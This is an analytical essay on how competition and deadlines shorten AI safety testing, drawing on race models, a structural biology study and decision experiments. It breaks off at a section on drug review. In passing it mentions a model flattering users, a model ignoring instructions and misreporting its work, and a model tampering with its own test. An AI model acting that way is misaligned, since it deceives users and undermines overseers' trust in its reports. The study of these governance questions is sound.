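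A developer can easily overlook what users lose by waiting, because those losses don't appear in its accounts. Suppose that for each week of delay the developer loses 1 and its would-be users lose another 2. Testing for one week then minimizes the total loss, at 8. A developer that bears all the possible harm but ignores its users' losses will test for three weeks, which raises the total loss to 10.25. Ignoring users' losses therefore makes wrongful delay more likely, whereas ignoring harm to outsiders makes wrongful release more likely.

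Delay affects users differently. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to publish weights, includes a yearly loss from delay and the harm that accumulates before and after release. It distinguishes between defenders who get the AI model during the waiting period, those who later find a substitute, and those who have neither. Giving defenders early access reduces the harm from delay. However, delay also prevents less harm if attackers can find a substitute elsewhere.

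## How competition shortens testing, in models and in structural biology

Without rivals, a developer loses only a little for each week it waits, but it can lose most of the reward in a single day if a rival releases a similar model first and signs up the customers. Economists call this pre-emption and have long studied it in patent races. It also happens in science, where the first team to publish a result gets most of the credit.

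*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) describes researchers who each have a breakthrough in private and choose how long to let the idea mature before disclosing it. Waiting improves the work but gives someone else time to publish first. A developer deciding how long to test a finished model faces much the same choice.

### Quality against the risk of coming second

The mathematics is simplest for one researcher who faces a constant risk. Let *Q*(*m*) be the quality of the work after *m* months, and let *r* be the rate at which a rival finishes, so that the chance of still being first after *m* months is *e*^(−*rm*). If coming second brings nothing, the expected reward is *Q*(*m*)*e*^(−*rm*). A little more time raises quality by the proportion *Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) and lowers the chance of being first by the proportion *r*. The researcher should stop when the two are equal:

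*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r*

If quality rises quickly at first and then levels off, following *Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*m*), the best stopping point gives a quality of 1/(1 + *r*).

| Rate *r* | Chance that a rival finishes in a given month | Best time to stop | Quality | Chance of being beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.4 months | 0.91 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.1 months | 0.67 | 42% |
| 1 | 63% | 0.7 months | 0.50 | 50% |

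A faster rival makes the researcher stop sooner, and the researcher is still more likely to lose. The best time to stop also depends heavily on the reward for coming second. If second place brings half the reward instead of nothing, the best time to stop at *r* = 0.5 doubles to 2.2 months, and quality rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

Better tools raise quality only if rivals don't get them too. At *r* = 0.5, software that makes quality improve twice as fast would raise it from 0.67 to 0.80. If rivals use the same software and finish at twice the rate, quality goes back to 0.67, and everyone gets there in half the time. Bobtcheff and colleagues likewise find contrasting effects from making researchers better at discovering ideas and making them better at developing ideas. OpenAI's argument that automation has made its testing more efficient therefore omits that automation also speeds up its competitors.

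In a real race, *r* varies with how long the rivals decide to wait, and when one side hurries, the other has more reason to hurry too. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that a race between two similar researchers has a single equilibrium, a pattern of waiting in which neither would gain by changing only their own wait.

### Rushed work on protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this reasoning on structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In their own model, scientists also choose which project to work on. A project's importance raises the reward by the same factor whenever the project is finished, so importance alone doesn't change the best time to stop. But important projects attract more rivals, which makes everyone stop sooner. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their most hurried work on the most important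 problems.

To solve a protein's structure, scientists usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending longer on the crystal or the fit can give a better structure. They deposit the result in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Its software scores how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them, and how many of the protein's bonds sit at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these scores into an index of quality. Most sciences have no such index, so it is hard to tell careful work in them from work on a popular subject.

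They studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They measured a project's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite it in its first three years, using only facts scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. These facts explained about 18% of the variation in citations, so the measure is rough.

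Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race, meaning that a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar structure when the first team's came out. Scientists went from the X-ray session to the deposit more than two months faster for the high-potential structures, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

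Adjusting for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. This is some evidence against the explanation that important proteins are harder to solve. Among projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in speed was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Structural genomics groups provide a better check. Their job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and they care less about being first. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If important proteins are harder, these groups should also do worse on them. They did, but by much less. Subtracting their decline from that of the other scientists leaves a quality gap of about 0.4 standard deviations and a speed-up of more than four months, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.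 They consider 0.4 a conservative estimate because the genomics groups may also feel some competition. On proteins of low potential, both sets of scientists produced work of similar quality.

The same comparison suggests that elapsed time is a poor measure of care. The genomics groups deposited their structures over a year sooner on average than other scientists, partly because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and the structures were no lower in quality. Similarly, two weeks of AI testing may include days when the testers learn nothing, such as those spent waiting for access.

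Evidence from actual races is weaker. Scientists who turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were hardly any worse. Hill and Stein reply that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that counting actual races is a poor way to measure that fear. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species, because medical interest makes races for human proteins more common. Scientists finished the human proteins about two months sooner, with quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports their explanation only if the two groups of proteins don't differ in any other way that affects quality. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the lower quality, because human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex.

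Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. Some, chosen at random, read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Expecting a rival also reduced the checks they planned, such as repeating the key experiments, but only by 3.4% on an index of six checks. The researchers put the same questions to scientists in other fields, for a total of 8,237 responses. Expecting a rival shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all of them.

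Only about a tenth of the structural biologists who received the survey completed it, and their answers about an imaginary project had no consequences, though Tiokhin and Derex have tested a similar prediction in the laboratory. Oddly, planned time fell by a third while the number of planned checks barely changed. Perhaps the scientists meant to work longer hours, or to do the same checks less thoroughly. If AI developers did the latter, a system card would list the same tests as before, and readers would have to look at the number of attempts to notice the difference.

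Scientists may also overestimate the danger of being beaten. Survey respondents who imagined a project suited to a middling journal put the chance of a rival at 57%, and those who imagined one suited to a top journal put it at 72%. In the archive, only about 8% of structures from scientists outside the genomics groups were in a race. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Hill and Stein could count a race only if both teams deposited a structure, whereas the survey asked about anyone working on a very similar project. Some of the gap may still reflect overestimation. In the numerical example, a researcher who behaves as if *r* were 0.5 when it is 0.1 stops at a quality of 0.67 instead of 0.91 and gives up about a sixth of the expected reward. An AI company that overestimates how close a rival's secret model is could make the same mistake.

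### How much the rushing cost

Scientists often solved the same protein again later, and counting only the best version of each structure closes about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the best version took an average of just over four years to appear, and whoever made it usually had to start again with a new crystal, at a cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which repeat structures count as repairs. Including uncertainty about the cost of each structure widens the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

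The totals are less reliable than the estimates of quality. Scientists would probably have redone some structures anyway as their equipment improved. The calculation also omits the benefit of having a rough structure several years earlier and the harm from slower drug research. By one published standard, about 35% of the structures from scientists outside the genomics groups were not detailed enough for designing drugs.

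An AI company can often repair a model far more quickly than biologists can correct a published structure. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI replaced it within days. But a repair doesn't undo harm the model has already done, and it doesn't fix copies of published weights. Other scientists are also free to ignore a poor structure, while people attacked with the help of a model have no such choice.

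Hill and Stein expect similar results in other fields if people agree about which projects are valuable, if coming second carries a real penalty, and if extra time reliably improves the work. AI companies agree that more capable models are valuable. Extra time reliably improves some parts of testing, for example by allowing more runs, but finding a new kind of fault can depend on someone having the right idea.

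Important projects probably attract fewer extra competitors in AI than in structural biology. A biology laboratory can choose among thousands of proteins, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a more valuable model won't bring in many new competitors. The penalty for coming second is harder to estimate, and the best-known theoretical model of an AI race assumes that it can be enormous.

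### A race to build the first very powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

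Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, ability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The calculation is easiest if no team knows any team's ability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, because a disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling either the number of teams or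 their enmity halves the level of safety.

If every team knows every team's ability, only the top two teams matter. The runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its safety far enough below the leader's. This is worth the risk unless the leader's safety is already as low as Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's advantage in ability. The smaller its advantage, the less safety the leader can maintain without giving the runner-up a reason to try to overtake it.

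With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions. The danger is always lowest when teams have no such information.

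The other patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters a great deal (*μ* = 6, *e* = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With two teams, when ability matters much less (*μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 56% if each team knows only its own ability to 42% if everyone knows everyone's.

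The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on a scale on which adding one unit of safety sets a team back as much as losing one unit of ability. Nobody has measured either for AI companies. The model's teams also choose their level of safety only once, with no customers, courts or regulators to restrain them.

The assumption that one company wins decisively is a poor fit for the AI market in 2026. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost some weeks of sales but kept its place in the market. The assumption may fit better if a model can greatly speed up the development of its successors, because a lead of a few months could then grow. Nobody knows whether the lead would grow or rivals would catch up by copying, but a company that believes a lead would be decisive will act on that belief either way.

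The result about information applies only to knowledge of how capable the teams are. Knowledge of how careful they are could make the race safer, because each company could agree to wait and check that the others were waiting too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements and joint projects as ways out of the race, and acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder. System cards disclose both capabilities and safeguards. An outside tester who confirmed that a company had met a safety standard, without publishing the model's scores, would reassure rivals and give them less reason to hurry than a system card does.

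### When competition can make releases safer

Rivals can also make a developer more careful, if it would lose more from a faulty release than it would gain by coming first. In the earlier example, let *Q* be the chance that a model has no serious fault on release. Suppose that a developer that releases a faulty model earns nothing from it and also loses *L* times the reward, because a court awards damages or customers leave. If the developer tests for the best length of time, the chance that its released model is faulty is *r*/[(1 + *r*)(1 + *L*)]. At *r* = 0.5, this is 33% if *L* is zero, 17% if *L* is 1, and 3% if *L* is 9.

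Competition can raise both *r* and *L*. A monopolist whose reward shrinks by about 10% for each month it waits, and whose customers have nowhere else to go after a failure, has *r* = 0.1 and *L* = 0. It releases a faulty model 9% of the time. If a rival arrives and *r* rises to 0.5, the developer will hurry, but its customers can now leave after a failure. Competition makes its releases safer if the loss from customers leaving is more than about 2.7 times the reward, and more dangerous if the loss is smaller.

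Legal liability would work this way only if victims could trace the harm to the company and the company could pay. The lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users may show how willing courts are to hold AI companies liable. For a large enough catastrophe, liability is a much weaker deterrent, because a company can't lose more than it has.

A fault damages a developer's reputation only if people find out about it and mind it. Many of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have hurt customers, since a business that hires an agent doesn't want it to ignore instructions or misreport its work. A rival with a more honest agent could win those customers. Customers would have little reason to switch because their current model was too willing to help with a cyberattack on someone else. They may even reward a fault, as when users seemed to like the flattering update OpenAI was testing. Competition is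 therefore more likely to improve reliability for paying users than protection for outsiders.

A secure lead also gives a developer time to test. Suppose that *r* = 0.5 but no rival can finish for the first three months. The developer should then test for all three months, and quality reaches 0.95 instead of 0.67. A two-week lead would not lengthen testing, because the developer would have tested for 1.1 months anyway. It would only improve the developer's chance of winning. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that some leads are long enough to allow more testing, provided the leader knows it has one and uses it to test.

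According to Hill and Stein, when a team of structural biologists announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams once usually left it time to finish the structure. This suited the work, because growing the crystal depended mostly on luck and the later steps mostly on patience. Teams stopped doing this as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to make finishing second more rewarding by promising not to count a rival's recent publication of a similar result against a paper.

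AI companies would find it harder to copy the old custom of standing aside for a rival. A protein has only one structure to find, so a second team adds little once the first has its crystal. Rival AI models are different products, and a company that stood aside for three months would lose sales as well as credit. The other companies would also have to trust the leader to use the time for testing rather than to extend its lead.

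### When cautious developers disagree

More developers can mean more danger even if none of them is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the best for everyone but judge the facts differently. If any one of them can take a step alone, such as publishing dangerous research, the most optimistic person determines whether the step is taken. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

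Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten developers, it is about 40%. To lower that chance to 5% with five developers, each would need an error rate of about 1%.

AI companies' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar tests and sometimes the same outside testers. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous release would stay at 5%, but all five dangerous models would then come out together. The curse is also worse when companies publish their models' weights. Attackers need only one copy, so one company that publishes dangerous weights can defeat the caution of the other four. If the models stay on their owners' servers, the careful companies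 still reduce the number of dangerous models in use, and the careless one can withdraw its own.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position pool their evidence, since some disagreements disappear once everyone has the same facts. If they can't, each should demand stronger evidence before acting. In one of their examples, the only person able to take the step should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but if four people could each take it, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

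The developers could also vote. If a release required three of the five to judge the model safe, and their errors were independent, the chance of releasing a dangerous model would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. Giving every developer a veto would lower it further, but any one of them could then block a safe model by mistake. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the group would block it 23% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues consider this a form of the same curse and give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

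*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that history doesn't support the advice of Bostrom and colleagues. They had raised this doubt themselves, noting that much progress came from people who acted against the opinion of their peers, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to everyone else with access to them. They reply that lone successes may be more memorable than lone failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so heavily that some excess of it did good. This leaves the historical question open, but these cases are a poor guide to publishing model weights, where one serious mistake could outweigh many successes and nobody could undo it.

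Racing makes the curse worse because it changes how a company interprets its rivals' caution. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its model is safe, and its test passes 80% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. If the model passes, the odds of safety rise to 16 to 1. If the company then learns that two rivals' very similar models failed equally good, independent tests, the chance that its own model is safe falls to about 41%. A company that wanted only to avoid harm would stop and look for what its test had missed, but one that wanted to be first might see the failures as leaving it with two fewer competitors.

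Even a careful company can treat a rival's delay as evidence of danger only if it knows the reason for the delay, which may just be a shortage of computing power. It also needs the rival's figures to compare with its own, and OpenAI did not publish these for GPT-6.1 Astra.

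## Laboratory experiments on decisions under time pressure

The public record of AI releases has no comparison group and seldom a right answer against which to judge a decision. An experimenter can supply both by giving some people plenty of time for a problem with a known answer, hurrying others, and counting the mistakes. Hill and Stein surveyed scientists about what they would do if they expected a rival. Psychologists and economists have also watched people make hurried decisions, though mostly students working on tasks that take minutes.

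### Searching for less information

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), an early version of their 1988 article, Payne, Bettman and Johnson had students at Duke University choose between gambles on a computer. Each problem offered four gambles, each with four possible outcomes, and a student could win up to $9.99. Twenty boxes on the screen hid the probabilities and payoffs. A box stayed open only while the student pointed the mouse at it, so the computer could record what each student looked at and for how long. Each student solved 20 problems with no time limit and 20 with a limit, which was 15 seconds for the first group and 25 seconds for the second.

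| | 16 students: no limit | 16 students: 15 seconds | 10 students: no limit | 10 students: 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened, counting repeats | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Accuracy (0 = random choice, 1 = best choice) | 0.62 | 0.48 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

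With 15 seconds, students hurried, looked at less information, and concentrated slightly more on the most likely outcome. They also tended to compare all four gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, instead of working out the value of each gamble in turn. With 25 seconds, they hurried and looked at less information but didn't change their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then skip some information, and switch to a simpler rule only when that isn't enough.

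The order of the three stages is inferred from two small groups with different time limits. Nobody observed the same person going through all three, and even at 15 seconds the change of method was of borderline statistical significance. The change itself has more support, as Pachur (2022) cites experiments from 1988, 2008 and 2016 in which people relied more on simple rules when short of time.

Both time limits reduced students' accuracy in the first half of the session, but with practice, students did about as well in the second half with a limit as without one. However, they had 40 similar problems to practise on in under an hour, whereas an AI company makes only a few major release decisions a year.

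*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) used a rival instead of a deadline. In the experiment, 260 students at Arizona State University saw grids of 25 black tiles, each hiding a yellow or blue tile. They uncovered as many as they liked, one at a time, and then guessed which colour was more common. They gained 15 cents for a right guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded guesses of one of these students, and won or lost nothing on a grid if the rival had already guessed it correctly.

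Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than students who played alone (95% interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their chance of guessing correctly was 7 percentage points lower (3 to 11). In a second version, students had to solve a sum before uncovering each tile, so they could also beat the rival by working faster. Students with a rival solved the sums at about the same speed as those who played alone, but uncovered about three fewer tiles and were again 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that it didn't do so here because guessing early may have been easier than doing sums faster.

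This is good evidence that competition reduced the search, because the journal had approved the hypotheses and analysis before the researchers collected their data. It doesn't show that the students decided badly. Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player facing a careful rival earns the most by uncovering the same number of tiles or fewer, and they found no sign that competing students earned less per minute. Competition did make the students' answers worse, and in science or AI, the people who relied on such answers would bear the loss.

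The rivals in this game were recordings of people who had played without competition, so unlike live rivals, they could not speed up in response. On the other hand, the students could not skip a grid or look for one without a rival, as scientists sometimes can with research problems.

### Accepting weaker evidence

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with a model that resembles Wald's sequential test, in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary and then decides. By Tiokhin and Derex's method, a player who has uncovered six yellow tiles and one blue can be 88% sure that most of the tiles are yellow, or odds of about 7 to 1. A player whose boundary is 5 to 1 will have stopped by then, while one whose boundary is 19 to 1 will keep uncovering tiles.

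If both answers are equally likely at the start and evidence arrives steadily in small, independent steps, someone who stops at odds of *B* to 1 is wrong with probability 1/(1 + *B*). The average time to a decision is proportional to ln *B* × (*B* − 1)/(*B* + 1). Suppose that reaching 19 to 1 takes a team of testers ten days on average:

| Odds at which the team decides | Chance of error | Average time |
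|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 17 days |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | 10 days |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 6.6 days |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 3.1 days |

In this account, time pressure lowers the boundary. Testers understand each result as well as before but decide after fewer results. Lowering the required odds from 19:1 to 4:1 saves about seven days and quadruples the errors. Pressure can also make the evidence poorer, for example if testers read each transcript too quickly to notice something odd. They then need more time to reach the same odds, and if the deadline is fixed, they have to lower the boundary further.

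The model also explains why a first impression matters more when time is short. Suppose an AI system is dangerous, but the team starts out believing, for no good reason, that the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of safety. If the team waits for odds of 19 to 1 before deciding, its chance of wrongly calling the system safe rises from 5% to about 10% because of this bias. If it stops at 4 to 1, the chance rises from 20% to about 47%, because the team started halfway to the boundary.

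### Which evidence counts for more

In experiments published in 1983, Kruglanski and Freund found that when people were short of time, the first things they learned about a person had more influence on their final impression. They also relied more on ethnic stereotypes, and their numerical estimates stayed closer to the number they had started from. These effects were weaker when people expected someone to evaluate their judgement.

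Staff at an AI company may watch a model's coding and mathematics scores rise for months before they see the last safety test results. If early impressions work the same way there as in the experiments, a hurried team will give those results too little weight. Expecting scrutiny might help, but that probably depends on who does the scrutinising, since a manager may also have to answer to the chief executive for a missed launch date.

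Time pressure can make people more cautious. In Wright's 1974 experiment, *The Harassed Decision Maker*, students judging cars under time pressure considered fewer features and gave more weight to the bad ones. If release decisions worked the same way, a worrying test result would more easily deter a hurried developer, and time pressure would lead to mistaken delays rather than mistaken releases.

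But Wright's students lost nothing by rejecting a car. A developer that rejects a launch loses sales and perhaps its lead, so "bad news" could just as well mean news of a rival's release. Payne and colleagues describe the finding of Wright and others more broadly, saying that people under time pressure give more weight to the most important information. If so, the effect depends on what the decision-maker already considered most important. A security team and a sales team could read the same file under the same deadline and become more certain of opposite conclusions.

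### Groups and what only one member knows

Release decisions usually involve several people who know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985) observed that group discussion tends to reflect the biases caused by how information is spread among members, and does little to correct them. Members repeatedly discuss facts they all know, and may never mention a fact that only one of them knows.

Psychologists study how groups pool information with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone has favour the wrong choice and the group can find the right one only by sharing what individual members know. Kelly and Karau's 1999 experiment asked groups of three to choose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should market. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, reports that hurrying helped when members already leaned towards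 the better drug and hurt when they leaned mildly towards the worse one. When they leaned strongly towards the worse drug, hurrying seemed to help, though this result only approached statistical significance.

Bowman doubted the last result. Kelly and Karau had told the hurried groups to imagine a stressful situation and decide as quickly as possible, but all the groups reported feeling little pressure. The hurried groups also had to imagine reporting to the company's president, which may have made them more careful.

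He repeated the condition in which most group members start out strongly preferring the wrong option, using 354 students in 118 groups. Every group could win a $60 prize for choosing the better drug, but the hurried groups also had to be among the fastest. The hurried groups talked for an average of 3.6 minutes and the others for 11.9. Before the discussion, 87% of the students preferred the worse drug, whereas 82% of a separate sample who saw all the facts at once preferred the better one.

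| What members had during the discussion | Unhurried groups that chose correctly | Hurried groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memory | 20% of 15 | 19% of 16 |
| Their fact sheets | 45% of 29 | 23% of 30 |
| Fact sheets marking what only they knew | 71% of 14 | 43% of 14 |

Overall, about 45% of the unhurried groups chose correctly, compared with 27% of the hurried ones. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, because the facts had been arranged to mislead. The effect of hurrying seems to vary between the rows, but there were too few groups to confirm this.

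Marking the sheets helped hurried groups do about as well as unhurried groups with plain ones, although this comparison rests on only 14 hurried groups. Hurried groups also reported spending more of their discussion on facts that every member knew. *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups*, a 2012 article that appears to report the same experiment, adds that groups with sheets talked more about unshared facts than shared ones, especially when they were not in a hurry.

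Karau's *Group interaction and group decision-making* reports much the same result from a similar experiment in which members kept their fact sheets. Time pressure made decisions worse only when members strongly preferred the wrong drug at the start, and labelling the unshared facts improved decisions. Two experiments now contradict the tentative 1999 finding that hurrying helps such groups.

Karau and Kelly (2004), in *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, explain results like these with their Attentional Focus Model. In this model, time pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most central to the task, which helps if that information is enough for a good decision and hurts if it isn't. Bowman points out that the model can explain his results and the opposite ones equally well, because it doesn't predict which facts a group will find central.

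Everyone at a release meeting has probably seen the main test scores, but perhaps only one tester has read the transcript in which the model tampered with its own test. If the scores look good and the meeting is short, the tampering is the kind of fact most likely to go unmentioned. Hurrying would do less harm, and might even help, if the scores alone would lead to the right decision. How often they would is unknown, because companies don't publish what each person at such a meeting knew.

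How a meeting begins may also matter. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which people who first heard which job candidate other group members preferred were worse at finding the best one, even though they then received all the group's information. A memory test suggested that they had paid less attention to the information. Opening a release meeting by asking who favours launching could have the same effect. In *Is a Meeting Worth the Time*, Medvec, Berger and colleagues recommend collecting information from each member privately during the meeting. They acknowledge that an executive may not want more information, because some meetings are held to push a decision through.

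Time pressure can also make some people participate less. *Gender diversity and team performance under time pressure* (Kearney, 2022) found, in an experiment with 142 teams of four, that time pressure hurt mixed-gender teams more than single-gender ones because members of mixed teams withdrew more from the work as the pressure rose. If outside testers or junior staff withdraw in the same way, a hurried company will lose some of the benefit of including them.

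### When hurrying does little harm

A simple rule can be better than a thorough method when there isn't time to finish the thorough one. Payne and colleagues showed this with a computer simulation of ten ways to choose between options. The most thorough method multiplies the value of each feature by its importance, adds the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. With eight options and eight features, this takes about 400 steps, or 50 per option, so a limit of 50 steps leaves time to score only about one option.

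A simpler rule, elimination by aspects, discards every option that falls below a minimum on the most important feature, then repeats this with the next feature until one option is left. Under the 50-step limit, its accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, on a scale where 0 is a random choice and 1 is the best one. The thorough method's accuracy fell from 1 to 0.2 in one of the four kinds of problem, and elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule in three of the four.

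An AI developer with one week to check for eight kinds of danger might likewise learn more from testing briefly for each than from studying one completely. Capability thresholds resemble elimination by aspects, because a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards however good it is at everything else. But the simulation measured the average value of the chosen option, so a rare disaster counted only in proportion to its probability. Brief tests are also more likely than thorough ones to miss a rare fault.

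People can also cope well when there is no fixed deadline but waiting reduces what they can earn, as participants generally did in the two experiments in *When time is money*. However, they earned less when told to concentrate on accuracy than when told to save effort. This is a small-scale example of wrongful delay, because participants who tried too hard to be right lost more by waiting than they gained from better choices.

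Kocher and Sutter's 2006 experiment used a game in which players do best by predicting one another's guesses. Players earned less under tight time limits than under loose ones. But when players with a tight limit were also paid more for deciding sooner, they decided faster and their decisions got no worse. Rewarding speed therefore need not make decisions worse, at least if people were not using all their time productively. Players in Tiokhin and Derex's experiment had little unproductive time to cut, because each extra second could give them another tile.

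Experts can decide quickly and well in situations they know. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes how they recognise a situation as typical, think of the usual response, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. A fire commander may never compare two plans, because the first one that comes to mind is usually good enough. But not all confident experts are reliable. Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

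Some AI testing meets these conditions. Someone who writes jailbreaks learns within seconds whether each one worked, and after thousands of attempts may quickly sense where a filter is weak. The staff who thought that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt slightly off had tried many earlier versions, so their unease may have deserved more weight than an ordinary hunch. Judging whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe does not meet the conditions, because executives make few such decisions, each model is unlike the last, and they may never learn whether holding one back was right.

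Studies of teams at work also show mixed results. Bowman cites a 2000 study in which product development teams under time pressure did not make worse products, and a 1981 study in which mock juries reached decisions in much the same way whatever their time limit. In *Folding Under Pressure or Rising to the Occasion*, Maruping, Venkatesh and colleagues (2015) studied 111 project teams and found that performance did not simply fall as pressure rose. They examined whether the effect depends on leaders who help a team manage its time. But *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups, concludes that time pressure generally harms performance because it limits how much people can think. The review separates performance from productivity, since a group can produce more per hour while doing each piece of work less well.

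### From minutes to weeks

The effect sizes in these experiments don't indicate how many wrongful releases a shorter testing window would cause, because companies face a different constraint. The students couldn't read 20 boxes carefully in 15 seconds. A company with two weeks can read every result it has, but it won't have results from tests that take longer than that. It can also adapt in ways the students couldn't, such as automating a test or rehearsing it before the model arrives, as OpenAI's preparedness team did for GPT-4o.

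Tiokhin and Derex's game more closely resembles deciding how long to test, because players had to gather the evidence themselves and could choose when to stop. The group experiments are more relevant to the final meeting, which may last an hour even if the testing took a month. Each specialist knows more than a student does, including more that the other specialists don't know, so specialists may need to share their knowledge even more than students do.

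The drug groups knew that one answer was right and that they could win money for finding it. People at a release meeting have no known right answer to find, and they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable even after sharing every fact. In that case, nobody can point to a single piece of information that should settle the decision.

The drug groups also had to choose one of the two drugs. Nijstad (2008) notes in *Choosing None of the Above* that researchers had not systematically studied when groups refuse all their options. People at a release meeting can refuse by asking for another week or by restricting who gets the model. This makes a hurried meeting safer if they feel free to ask, but a fixed launch date rules out the extra week, which would help most.

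An AI company could run a more realistic experiment on its own staff. It could choose an earlier release whose faults are now known and give the evidence it had before that release to teams who had not worked on the model. Some teams would get two hours and others two days, and half the teams in each group would also get a list of what only one tester had known. The company would learn whether more time or better sharing led more teams to find the fault. It would have to include some releases that turned out well, because otherwise a team could get every answer right by always voting to wait.

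## Deadlines in drug review and patent examination

Government agencies that review drugs and patents have made thousands of decisions under time limits. A drug reviewer spends months on a file, and patients suffer if the reviewer misses something. Public records show when the agency approved each drug and whether it later added a warning or took the drug off the market. But nobody randomly assigns drugs to hurried and unhurried reviewers, so most of the argument about these records is over whether the hurried decisions were simply the harder ones.

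### The review clock

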